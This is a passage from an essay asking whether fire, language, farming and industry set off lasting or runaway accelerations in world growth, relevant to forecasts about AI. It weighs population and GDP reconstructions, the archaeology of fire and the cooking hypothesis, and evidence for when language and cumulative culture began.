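# Did general-purpose technologies cause runaway growth? Fire, language, agriculture, industrialisation and automation compared

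## What runaway growth means and how past growth is measured

Economic growth is a rise over time in how much people produce. For most of human history it was too slow to notice within a lifetime, but today the world economy grows by a few percent a year. Accounts of this acceleration usually focus on the control of fire, language, farming, and the machines and engines of the industrial revolution. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) treat these technologies as precedents. In their view, each one made growth faster, and another could do the same.

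Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, states that growth accelerated markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with farming and with industry, and that hardly anyone foresaw either change. Because the growth rate has changed so much before, it might change again, though Roodman allows that it might fall. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky divides the past into phases before farming, after farming and since the industrial revolution, and asks whether a still faster phase could follow. The economist Robin Hanson had already quantified that idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes history as a few "growth modes", long periods of roughly constant growth, and extrapolates to an economy that doubles in weeks. Fire hardly figures in these statistical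 accounts because data are lacking, and Roodman prefers to start the data well after language had appeared.

"A faster path" is ambiguous, though, and the forecast about AI needs more than the weakest reading of it.

### One-off gains, lasting accelerations and runaway growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which output (or population) rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and in about 1,400 years at 0.05%.

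In an economy that grows by 0.05% a year, a plausible order of magnitude for the world after farming, a new technology could have three kinds of effect. It might produce a one-off gain, such as raising output by half, after which growth returns to 0.05%. It might cause a lasting acceleration, such as permanently tripling the growth rate to 0.15%. Or it might cause runaway growth, in which people find improvements faster as the economy gets larger, so that the growth rate doubles each time output doubles.

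| Output in | Year 0 | Year 1,000 | Year 2,000 | Year 2,600 | Year 2,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 100 | 165 | 270 | 370 | 400 |
| One-off gain of 50% | 150 | 250 | 410 | 550 | 590 |
| Rate triples to 0.15% | 100 | 450 | 2,000 | 4,900 | 6,200 |
| Rate doubles with every doubling | 100 | 165 | 370 | 1,600 | 12,000 |

In the runaway case the first doubling takes 1,386 years, the next 693, the next 347, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than about 2,773 years, so output would become infinite around then. Economists call this kind of curve hyperbolic. Output would still become infinite if each doubling raised the growth rate by only a tenth, but it would take about 15,000 years. No real economy can reach infinity, so a hyperbolic curve fitted to past data can at best describe a period before the feedback ran into a limit.

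For more than a thousand years, the runaway economy in the table is indistinguishable from one in which nothing happened, and it stays smaller than the economy with the one-off gain for over two thousand. The early part of a runaway process would therefore be very hard to detect in ancient data. Real one-off gains also take time. If the 50% gain had been spread over two centuries, it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in that period, and a historian with figures for those centuries alone would have seen the growth rate quintuple. The historian would need later figures to tell whether the acceleration lasted.

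### What makes a technology general-purpose

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s, in a paper whose title they framed as a question about whether such technologies were "engines of growth". As Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) summarise the idea in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, a general-purpose technology has many uses and enables further innovation in the industries that adopt it.

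Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give the fullest later treatment in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They list six characteristics of a general-purpose technology: it develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies; it makes many later inventions possible; some of those inventions change economic, social and political arrangements; it has no close substitutes; it has a wide range of applications; and it starts out crude and improves over a long time. In short, it is a technology, or a group of closely related technologies, that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to many further inventions. Cave and colleagues dispute the claim that it has no close substitutes, because electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology and it competed with gas for the household market in the 1930s.

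Bekar and colleagues deliberately left faster growth of the whole economy off the list. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau had defined a general-purpose technology partly by its "protracted aggregate impact", but if the definition requires a large effect on growth, researchers can no longer ask whether such technologies have one. Lasers are a difficult case because they are used in astronomy, shops and hospitals, and made possible things that nothing else could have done, yet they fitted into the existing economy without visibly changing its growth. Steam did eventually have a visible effect, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) dates its main effect on British productivity to about 80 years after James Watt's engine.

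More basically, the definition also cannot support the historical claim because a new general-purpose technology may only keep growth at its existing rate. An economy growing at a steady 2% a year needs a continuing supply of improvements to stay at 2%. Bekar and colleagues argue that a new technology can renew growth without a surge, by replacing an older one whose possibilities have run out. To tell whether a technology raised growth or only sustained it, researchers must estimate how the economy would have grown without it, and Cave and colleagues note that a suitable base case is often missing.

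Fire and language fit the definition only loosely. Fire has many uses and no close substitute, and pottery and metalworking depend on it. But the definition presupposes an economy with distinct sectors that adopt a technology at some rate, and foraging bands had little like that. Language is even harder to classify because it is partly a biological capacity. Bekar and colleagues define technology as the set of ideas that specify how to create economic value, and language looks more like a means of passing on such ideas. Lipsey and Carlaw begin the best-known list of general-purpose technologies with the domestication of plants, and treat fire and speech as things the listed technologies already relied on.

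### The Malthusian economy

Nobody recorded output for almost all of this period, so researchers use population instead. They base this on the work of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population tends to grow until the food supply limits it.

Suppose farmers in some region adopt a better plough and harvests rise by a fifth. At first everyone eats better, more children survive, and the population grows. But the amount of land is fixed, so each additional family works a smaller or poorer plot, and output per person falls until births and deaths balance again. The region ends up with more people at about the old standard of living. Economists call such an economy Malthusian. Its total output rises roughly in step with population, and the lasting evidence of better technology is a larger population.

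Gresham College's *The Economics of the Very Long Run* applies the label to some two million years, ending around 1800. J. Bradford De Long, an economic historian who extended estimates of world output back to one million BC, gives two pieces of evidence for it in a 2014 reprint of his estimates for the research centre Equitable Growth. First, a preindustrial population with ample food can roughly double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did, but world population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so food must have been scarce nearly everywhere. Second, adult men in preindustrial farming societies were about 63 inches tall, judging by their skeletons, compared with 69 today, which also suggests that food was scarce.

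Population does not always track output, however. The same skeletons show that men before farming were also about 69 inches tall, so living standards seem to have dropped when people took up agriculture, and a population count would then overstate the growth of output. Average income can also rise while population falls, as historians think happened among survivors of the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Population can also grow without new technology, because the climate improved or a disease receded. After about 1800, population no longer tracks output at all, as incomes climb and birth rates eventually fall.

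### What the evidence consists of

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, along with error ranges for population at particular dates from HYDE, a climate-modelling database. Roodman, who reproduces these ranges, notes that HYDE's compilers never say how confident they are that the true figures fall within them.

| Period | Evidence on population | Evidence on output | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
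| Before 10,000 BC | Archaeological sites, genetics, assumed densities | None; researchers assume subsistence | ±100% at 10,000 BC |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Settlements, radiocarbon counts, a few ancient censuses | Skeletons | ±75% at AD 1 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | Tax and household counts in some states | Wages and prices in a few places | Between the ranges for AD 1 and 1700 |
| 1500 to 1800 | Registers of births and deaths in some countries | Wages, prices, tax records | ±25% in 1700 |
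| Since 1800 | Modern censuses | Reconstructed, then official, national accounts | ±5% in 1900, ±1% in 2000 |

The standard population series for the time before farming rests on three figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people a million years BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Hanson dismissed them as "forty year old speculations" and substituted newer estimates, some of them genetic. Roodman doubts that the replacements are better. Genetic diversity in living people can be used to estimate roughly how many ancestors left descendants, which can be far fewer than the number alive at the time. Another of Hanson's substitutes, a population of half a million, comes from multiplying an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, but the correct product is nearly ten million.

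For the next period, archaeologists count the radiocarbon-dated samples from a region, century by century, and take more samples to mean more people. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, considers such archaeological series better grounded than the older guesses, and traces the standard population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC back to what appears to be one speculative paragraph in a single book. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the counts can track changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what objects they leave behind, as they were during the transition to farming.

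Population estimates improve once there are states and written records, but less than the published tables suggest. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines the source that most economists use, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and concludes that for most countries its figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. The atlas gives figures for Burma back to 400 BC, but the evidence McEvedy and Jones cite is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. For about a third of countries, they entered the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, which makes their figures a poor test of how that economy grew. They also preferred their world total for AD 1 because it better fit the "exponentially rising curve"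 that they expected population to follow.

That last step is a problem when the purpose is to learn what curve population followed. The agreement between different authorities is not much reassurance either. Roodman finds that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but explains this by authors copying and adjusting one another's numbers. Independent estimates for a particular region differ much more. Guinnane cites early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact that ranged from 1.2 to 18 million. Later work narrowed the range only to between 1.2 and 6.1 million.

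Errors of this size can make a slowdown in growth look like an acceleration, though they might not matter for the broad shape of history, since population has grown more than a thousandfold since 10,000 BC. On the standard figures, there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth then averaged about 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second, which looks like an acceleration of well over half. If the figure for AD 1 is raised by half to 255 million, which is comfortably within HYDE's range, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows instead. Christiano, who is otherwise sympathetic to the idea of continuous acceleration, singles out this sensitivity and accepts that the real error could easily be larger.

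Good population figures exist for some places. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield calculated annual totals for England back to 1541 by starting from the 1841 census and working backwards, subtracting births and adding deaths and net emigration. Few countries have the registers this method requires, and Guinnane stresses that modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century.

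Direct evidence on output is thinner. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* points out that nobody tried to estimate a nation's income systematically until at least the seventeenth century. For earlier dates, historians rely on what wage and price data they can find. The data points in the French series that Roodman uses become closely spaced from 1280, thanks to sources such as the building accounts for Chartres Cathedral. Angus Maddison, the economist whose life's work was compiling such evidence, estimated income per person for the whole world back to AD 1, though he relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for population before 1500. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* joins his growth rates to World Bank figures that begin in 1990, so a smooth line on a chart can combine conjecture with national accounts without showing where one ends and the other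 begins.

Some historians object to using gross domestic product (GDP) to compare economies over such long periods. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* argues that only a tiny fraction of ancient goods and services changed hands for money, so GDP, which is based on market prices, captures little of the ancient economy. Emanuele Felice, whom De Long quotes in *Must-read* (2016), objects more narrowly that such comparisons assume differences in the cost of living between countries stayed the same for centuries or even millennia.

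### How De Long built a million years of output

De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998) extended the series back before Maddison's first date, and much of the later argument draws on its figures. Hanson adapted them, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used them to say that a naive extrapolation implies massive increases in growth over the coming century.

De Long began with population, using the series that the economist Michael Kremer had compiled in 1993 from Deevey, McEvedy and Jones, and others. He cautioned that although the various authorities agree with one another, this does not make them right.

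De Long then estimated income per person from population growth, using the relationship between the two from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. In that period, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. His estimate for a century in which population grew by 0.1% a year is therefore about $117 higher than for a century with no growth. The method gives roughly $340 per person in one million BC and $722 in 1800.

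De Long then adjusted for new goods. He judged that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by a further factor of four. He called the choice somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without it. He multiplied income per person by population to get total output, or gross world product, which was about $10 million in one million BC, $175 billion in 1800 and $41 trillion in 2000.

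Before 1800, De Long's output series is very nearly a population series expressed in dollars. Between one million BC and 1800, population rises 7,200-fold while income per head only doubles, and even that doubling is derived from the population figures. Fitting a curve to De Long's ancient output therefore amounts to fitting it to Kremer's population numbers again.

Roodman also objects to the income step because De Long estimated the link between income and population growth in a period when the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions, then applied it to the period when those conditions held. De Long's results fit poorly with the estimates that Maddison later published. Maddison estimated that average income fell from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000 and then rose to $566 by 1500, whereas De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494 in the first thousand years and barely changing in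 the next five hundred. Roodman's replacement assumes $400 a head up to 10,000 BC and lets income rise with population between Maddison's dates. He admits that it shows income falling across the Black Death, when it probably rose.

The adjustment for new goods affects the comparison between eras more directly. It raises the estimated growth of gross world product between 1800 and 2000 from 2.1% to about 2.8% a year. It doesn't change the growth rates before 1800, so it makes the industrial break a third larger. Roodman reasonably drops the adjustment because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and nobody has adjusted for that.

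In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman concedes that "the data are so bad" that elaborate statistics may add little to verbal argument. That seems right for the millennia before 1500, but the break around 1800 is much harder to attribute to bad data. On De Long's figures without the new-goods adjustment, output grew by about 0.36% a year between 1500 and 1800. At that rate, the world could have reached modern output only if output in 1800 had been almost thirty times De Long's estimate.

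## The control of fire

Nobody has output figures for the period when people began using fire, and Deevey's three population estimates span nearly a million years. However, archaeologists can date burnt bones and old hearths, and experiments and studies of living people give a fair idea of how fire was useful.

### What fire made possible

Fire's most important direct benefit was probably food. In *Human adaptation to the control of fire*, Wrangham and Carmody (2010) explain why a cooked meal provides more energy than the same ingredients raw. People absorb starch and protein in the small intestine. Microbes in the large intestine digest what is left, and the body then recovers perhaps half the energy in carbohydrates and none of the energy in protein. Cooking increases the share digested in the small intestine by 12–35% for starchy foods such as wheat and potato, and by 45–78% for egg protein.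 Soft food also takes less work to digest. Pythons used 12–13% less energy digesting cooked meat than raw.

Fire also kept people warm, lit their evenings and deterred predators. Wrangham and Carmody cite records of ten deaths or serious maulings by lions and leopards among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, between 1910 and 1960. Nine happened where no fire was burning. The contrast is more striking because the !Kung normally keep fires going all night, so nights without one were presumably rare.

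People began using fire to make other things much later. The archaeologist Rob Davis, in *400,000-year-old Neanderthal Fire-Making Technology*, dates the first visible cases to about 300,000 years ago: wooden spears with fire-hardened tips, birch tar that glued stone points to handles, and stone that toolmakers heated to improve it. The timeline in *Burn Selection* (2026) places heat-treated stone tools later, between 174,000 and 72,000 years ago. Pottery and metals came far later still. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*, writes that ancient hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) also burned some landscapes to attract game.

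### Using, keeping and making fire

Hominins could benefit from fire long before they could light one. Davis describes a progression that began with foraging on land that a wildfire had just burned. Later, people carried embers away and kept a fire going, but if it went out they had to wait for another lightning strike. Once they could make fire, they could have it whenever they wanted. Sandgathe (2017), in *Identifying and Describing Pattern and Process in the Evolution of Hominin Use*, stresses that researchers need to define "controlled" and "habitual" use before they can date either. Some of the disagreement over dates comes from researchers dating different things.

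Two open-air sites in Kenya, Koobi Fora and Chesowanja, have possible traces of fire use from roughly 1.5 million years ago. Wildfires are common on the savanna, and *The discovery of fire by humans* (2016) describes a natural source for the lumps of baked clay at Chesowanja as hard to rule out.

Burnt material deep inside a cave is better evidence because wildfire cannot easily reach it. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) examines the bones of small mammals that owls had eaten and coughed up about 30 metres inside a South African cave. Burnt bone glows under blue light when viewed through a red filter, and strong heat changes its crystal structure in a way infrared measurements can detect. In the older of two layers, all 32 white and grey bones showed both signs of burning. The layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million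 years old, and the researchers favour the early end of that range. They think hominins carried in fire from outside, which ignited the owl pellets covering the cave floor. They found no sign of cooking. In Archaeology's *Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago* (2026), team member Michael Chazan describes the practice as "collecting a fire on the landscape" and infers that it was only occasional.

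The evidence for keeping fire is much stronger at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, where people about 790,000 years ago repeatedly burned wood in the same spots and left charred food plants and fish. *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (Stepka, Azuri et al., 2022) counts only a handful of sites worldwide before 500,000 years ago. It also reports burning at Evron Quarry, which has no visible trace of fire, so other sites may have gone unnoticed. Fire seems to have become widespread in Europe, Africa and the Levant between 350,000 and 200,000 years ago.

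That last estimate comes from *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025), which also reports the oldest known evidence that people could light fires. At Barnham in eastern England, the team excavated a patch of reddened clay more than 400,000 years old, with four heat-shattered handaxes beside it. Parts of the clay had reached over 750 °C. When they heated similar clay in the laboratory, the closest match came after a dozen or more four-hour firings, which suggests that people returned to the same hearth. Elsewhere on the site they found two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. They found no pyrite among more than 121,000 stones from the surrounding region, so they conclude that people brought it to the site to make fire.

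Before the Barnham find, the oldest evidence of fire-making was wear marks on French handaxes about 50,000 years old. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2018) attributed the marks to striking pyrite. *Use it or lose it* (2025) objects that Sorensen's team found no pyrite on the tools and that the person who made the comparison marks knew what result to look for. Sandgathe, a sceptic about early fire-making, called the Barnham pyrite "pretty compelling" in Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*.

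Hawks accepts the find but doubts that it shows when people first learned to make fire. Pyrite decays, and the Barnham pieces survive only because other iron minerals replaced it and kept its shape. People could therefore have been striking sparks for a very long time without leaving a trace. He also thinks ignition matters less than it seems, because people who depend on fire mostly rekindle it from saved embers. He is probably right as far as growth is concerned, because a group that kept a fire burning all year got most of the benefits, whether or not anyone could light a new one.

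### The cooking hypothesis

The boldest claim about fire is that it made us human. Human guts are only about 60% as large as expected for a primate of our weight, while our brains are unusually large, and both organs use a lot of energy. According to Richard Wrangham's cooking hypothesis, cooking made food softer and easier to digest, which allowed teeth and guts to shrink over many generations, and the energy saved supported bigger brains.

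Wrangham and Carmody know of no human population that has lived on raw wild food. They cite a survey of 513 long-term raw-foodists in Germany. About half the women on a completely raw diet had stopped menstruating, even though they had blenders and farm produce from all over the world. This is good evidence that people now depend on cooking, but it doesn't show when that dependence began.

Wrangham and Carmody date the control of fire by looking for the species in which teeth and guts shrank. They argue that *Homo sapiens* appeared too late and that its predecessor, *Homo heidelbergensis*, had changed too little. That leaves *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago. It had smaller back teeth, a ribcage that suggests a smaller gut, and a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres, compared with 600 in *Homo habilis*. It was also poorly built for climbing and probably slept on the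 ground, which would have been dangerous without a fire.

This reasoning uses the anatomy to date the cooking, so the anatomy cannot also be independent evidence that cooking caused the change. Other diets might also explain the anatomy. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) points to experiments in which cutting food with stone tools reduced the need for chewing, and proposes that the first fires served to preserve meat and guard it from other animals.

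Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, object that brain volume rose along a roughly straight line, with no change in the trend when fire appeared. They consider Gesher Benot Ya'aqov the earliest site with strong evidence of controlled fire. By about the time of those fires, *Homo antecessor*, a species known from Spain, already had a brain of 1,100 cubic centimetres or more, nearly twice the size of *Homo habilis*'s. They also cite a comparison of 100 mammal species, which found that those with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts.

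Their own feeding experiment, in which mice got no more energy from roasted beef than from raw, is less convincing. In *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* (2016), mice fed cooked beef or sweet potato kept their weight, while mice fed raw food lost weight despite eating more calories. Both experiments lasted only days, and the German survey of people seems more informative than either.

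The new Wonderwerk dates support Wrangham somewhat, since they indicate that early *Homo erectus* used fire. But a species can't adapt to cooked food that it eats only occasionally, and the cave contains no sign of cooking. Wrangham conceded in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic* (2017) that "no solution is satisfactory" at present. Regular cooking probably helped sustain the largest brains, but the early increase in brain size seems to need another explanation.

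### What growth followed

Even if Wrangham is entirely right, the result was a change in bodies over more than a million years. The only economic growth anyone could look for this early is population growth.

Cooking could have raised birth rates. Cooked food is soft and carries fewer germs, so mothers can wean children sooner, and better-fed mothers become fertile again sooner. Wrangham and Carmody note that women in foraging societies give birth every two to four years, compared with every five or six for chimpanzees. In a Malthusian economy, though, faster reproduction mainly helps a population recover from disasters or fill new territory, up to the limit set by its food supply.

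Cooking also raised that limit. Suppose people got 30% more energy from the same plants and animals, the median gain in the starch experiments. Population could then rise by about 30%, less than half a doubling, and stop. If cooking took 100,000 years to spread, it would have added about 0.00026 percentage points to annual growth over that period.

By Deevey's figures, population grew by about 0.0003% a year between one million BC and 300,000 BC, doubling roughly every 230,000 years, and then by 0.00044% a year until 25,000 BC. Growth appears to have sped up by almost half around the time fire became common. But if there were 1.3 million people in 300,000 BC instead of one million, the acceleration disappears. The margin of error in HYDE is 100% even for 10,000 BC, so nobody could detect a change this small.

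Fire is unlikely to have caused a large acceleration in growth. If habitual fire had raised growth tenfold, to 0.003% a year from 300,000 BC onwards, one million people would have become six billion by 10,000 BC, but the standard figure is four million. A tripling would have produced about 14 million, which is hard to reconcile with that figure but not impossible, because the starting number is so uncertain. Even the tripled rate would have been about a fortieth of the average between 10,000 BC and AD 1.

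An acceleration might be visible in tools but not in population figures. The table compares the dates, using brain volumes from Cornélio and colleagues and population figures from Deevey.

| Years ago | Fire | Tools | Brain volume (cubic cm) | World population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 1.07 million | Occasional, at Wonderwerk | First rough handaxes at Wonderwerk | 800–880 (*Homo ergaster*) | No estimate |
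| 1 million to 750,000 | Repeated hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov | More regular handaxes at Wonderwerk | 1,100–1,150 (*Homo antecessor*) | 125,000 |
| 400,000 to 200,000 | Pyrite at Barnham, then widespread use | Hardened spears, tar, stone points on handles | 1,100–1,370 (*Homo heidelbergensis*) | 1 million |
| 174,000 to 27,000 | Common, but patchy among Neanderthals | Heat-treated stone | 1,250–1,400 (*Homo sapiens*) | 3.34 million |

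At Wonderwerk, the first handaxes come from the same layer as the oldest burnt bones, but making handaxes doesn't require fire, and they then took hundreds of thousands of years to improve. A link between fire and new technology is more plausible from 500,000 to 300,000 years ago, when Davis and colleagues see a major transition in behaviour, with more sophisticated work in wood and bone and the use of adhesives, including tar, which can't be made without fire. But brains were also approaching modern size, so greater intelligence may explain both the mastery of fire and the better tools. Not everyone came to rely on fire once it was available. Amanda Henry, an archaeologist at Leiden University, suggests that Neanderthals may have used it only when the benefits outweighed the effort of making and tending it.

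### Fire as a precondition

One reply is that fire's effect on growth came later. Davis points out that farmers needed fire to turn crops into food, metalworkers needed it to extract metal from ore, and combustion powered the industrial revolution. If so, the later accelerations required fire.

Metals and steam engines plainly depended on fire. Farming's dependence is a little less clear, since the German raw-foodists do survive on farm produce, but a farming society without cooking would have fed fewer people and fed them worse.

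Still, fire could have been necessary for later growth without causing it to accelerate. People commonly used fire for some 200,000 years before farming, yet population growth remained below a thousandth of a percent a year. Whatever raised it after 10,000 BC must have involved something that changed around then, and people had long had fire. Fire also can't explain why some societies took up farming and others did not, because, as *Burn Selection* notes, every known preindustrial culture of *Homo sapiens* could control it.

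Farming and industry also depended on many things besides fire. Neither could have developed without hands or edible grasses, but nobody treats those as precedents for a jump in growth. Predicting how a new technology will affect growth requires cases in which growth changed after people adopted a technology, and evidence of how long the change took.

A better version of the reply is that a one-off gain can have lasting consequences if growth feeds on itself. In the earlier example of a runaway economy, output becomes infinite after about 2,773 years, but raising initial output by 30% shortens this to about 2,250 years. Fire might have hastened farming and industry in the same way, by supporting more people who could make discoveries. But the feedback would have had to work among perhaps a million foragers scattered across three continents, where a useful discovery could easily be lost with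 the group that made it unless people had a reliable way to pass it on.

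## Language and the build-up of shared knowledge

Language is the obvious way to pass on a discovery. Someone can explain how to get tar out of birch bark to a person who has never seen it done, and the explanation can keep circulating after the first speaker has died. Anthropologists call this build-up cumulative culture, and compare it to a ratchet because each generation starts roughly where the last one stopped. It leads to behaviour that no one could have invented alone, by one definition in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage*. Chimpanzees have traditions too, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* finds no evidence so far that these traditions build up beyond three-part tools.

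This makes language the strongest early candidate for runaway growth. But growth runs away only if existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. If a band learned one new technique every thousand years and never forgot any, its knowledge would grow by a smaller and smaller percentage. Language could have sped up the search by letting people combine techniques they heard about. Going from ten techniques to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Better techniques also feed more people, who make more discoveries and can tell one another about them.

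Speech does seem to help people learn practical skills. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, describes an experiment in which people learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone, and did better the more they could draw on gestures and spoken instruction. But simple know-how can survive without speech. Few researchers think the makers of very early stone tools talked as we do, yet Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the dated African record of these tools long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make them.

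### When people began to talk

Speech doesn't fossilise, so every date for it is indirect. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (Miyagawa et al., 2025) uses the family tree of living populations to estimate one. Genetic studies suggest that the first split in our species separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Both branches have languages that work in broadly similar ways, so the capacity for language must have existed before the split.

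To date the split, Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. The upper bounds of the estimates range from 110,000 to 210,000 years ago, and the lower bounds from 53,000 to 178,000. The nine whole-genome studies had a median of 136,000, and the team settled on 135,000, give or take 20,000.

That is the latest date for the capacity for language, and people may have been talking long before. Even this limit is uncertain. If members of the two branches still met and had children together after the split, a useful gene or the habit of talking could have spread from one branch to the other. We could then infer little about when language began from the fact that everyone has it today.

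Anatomical evidence is consistent with a much earlier date. The hyoid, a small bone that supports the tongue, looks much like a modern one in a Neanderthal skeleton from Kebara Cave in Israel. If Neanderthals talked, language may go back to the ancestors they shared with us, more than 500,000 years ago. Miyagawa and colleagues assume that Neanderthals didn't talk, and a throat that can make speech sounds does not prove that they spoke in sentences.

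Archaeologists also look for objects that seem to carry a shared meaning, such as beads, engraved eggshell and engraved ochre (a red pigment), on the theory that people who used symbols could probably talk. Miyagawa and colleagues think such behaviour became routine only about 100,000 years ago, and propose that language triggered it. That is 35,000 years after their date for the split, though uncertainty about the split means the gap could be anything from 15,000 to 55,000 years. This order of events is compatible with language being the trigger, but also with some other trigger. Tattoos, songs and stories leave nothing to dig up, so the oldest surviving beads may be much younger than the first symbols.

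### The "human revolution"

The case that language caused sudden change once looked stronger. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the orthodox view for a long time was that modern behaviour appeared suddenly in Europe around 50,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein defended a version of this view in Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), placing the change in East Africa about 45,000 years ago.

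Klein compared two groups who lived in the same caves on the South African coast. Those who camped there between about 120,000 and 60,000 years ago had brains as large as ours, made careful stone tools and buried their dead. But they didn't fish, almost never hunted buffalo, rarely made tools from bone and left no undisputed art. People who moved in around 20,000 years ago did all four. Klein suggested that between these two periods, a mutation reorganised the brain in a small East African population and possibly produced modern speech. That population's descendants then spread into Europe, where the Neanderthals vanished within a few thousand years.

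McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, had already reviewed the African evidence and found many of the supposed novelties tens of thousands of years earlier than they were thought to have appeared. These included blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, the use of aquatic resources, long-distance trade and decoration. They appeared at sites far apart in space and time, which suggested that Africans had developed the full set gradually.

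Klein was unconvinced. Some barbed bone harpoons from the Congo, supposedly 90,000 years old, showed less wear than the animal bones around them and might have slipped down from younger layers. Other early finds were too rare to be strong evidence, and might be "the work of an occasional premodern Leonardo". Klein said that numerous modern-looking objects indisputably much older than 45,000 years would change his mind.

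Archaeologists have since come close to meeting that condition. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* cites shell beads that become more common in Morocco and Algeria between 100,000 and 95,000 years ago, and engraved ochre and ostrich eggshell from southern Africa during a burst of innovation around 80,000 years ago. The case for the mutation has also weakened. Klein had pointed to FOXP2, a then newly discovered gene whose damaged form impairs language, but geneticists later found that Neanderthals had the same version as we do. Boeckx (2023) argues more generally that stories in which one or a few genetic changes sparked a recent cognitive revolution have lost their appeal.

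The gradual alternative has also needed revision. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African record region by region and found that many innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods of little change. In their view, it took "many millennia" for the population to reach the critical mass needed for a ratchet. This is awkward for any theory that language alone is enough to make knowledge accumulate, because much of this uneven record comes from people who, by Miyagawa's estimate, could already talk.

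### Counting the steps in stone tools

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, looked for evidence of cumulative culture in stone tools. They counted the different steps used to make tools over the last 3.3 million years, such as rotating the stone or preparing the surface to be struck. To estimate how complex tools can be without cumulative culture, they used the tools of other primates and experiments in which novices struck stones, or toolmakers chose at random where to strike.

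These baselines ranged from one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Tools older than 1.8 million years fell within that range. Tools made from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later tools took five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

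Neanderthals would then have had it too, and their tools did take nine to 13 steps to make. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi suggests that language may have been necessary for such technology, or may have evolved alongside it. If so, some form of language is more than four times as old as Miyagawa's minimum. Mesoudi adds that ropes, nets and wooden structures could have been cumulative even earlier without leaving a trace.

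The date is uncertain, however. In his 2022 thesis, Paige had dated the first tools above the baseline to 1.8 million years ago, because one Ugandan site of that age has a seven-step sequence. He also estimated from the raw data that the pace of change picked up at some point between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. But only 12 of his 56 sequences were older than 770,000 years, and a larger sample of recent tools is bound to include more elaborate ones. When he allowed for this and for measurement error, the range widened to almost the whole 3.3 million years, although the last million years remained the most likely period.

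The table sets Paige's counts beside the standard population figures.

| Period | Sequences | Steps | Median | World population near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 800,000 years ago | 12 | 2–7 | 5 | 125,000 |
| 770,000 to 12,000 years ago | 28 | 5–15 | 10 | 4 million |
| Last 12,000 years | 16 | 6–19 | 11.5 | 900 million (in 1800) |

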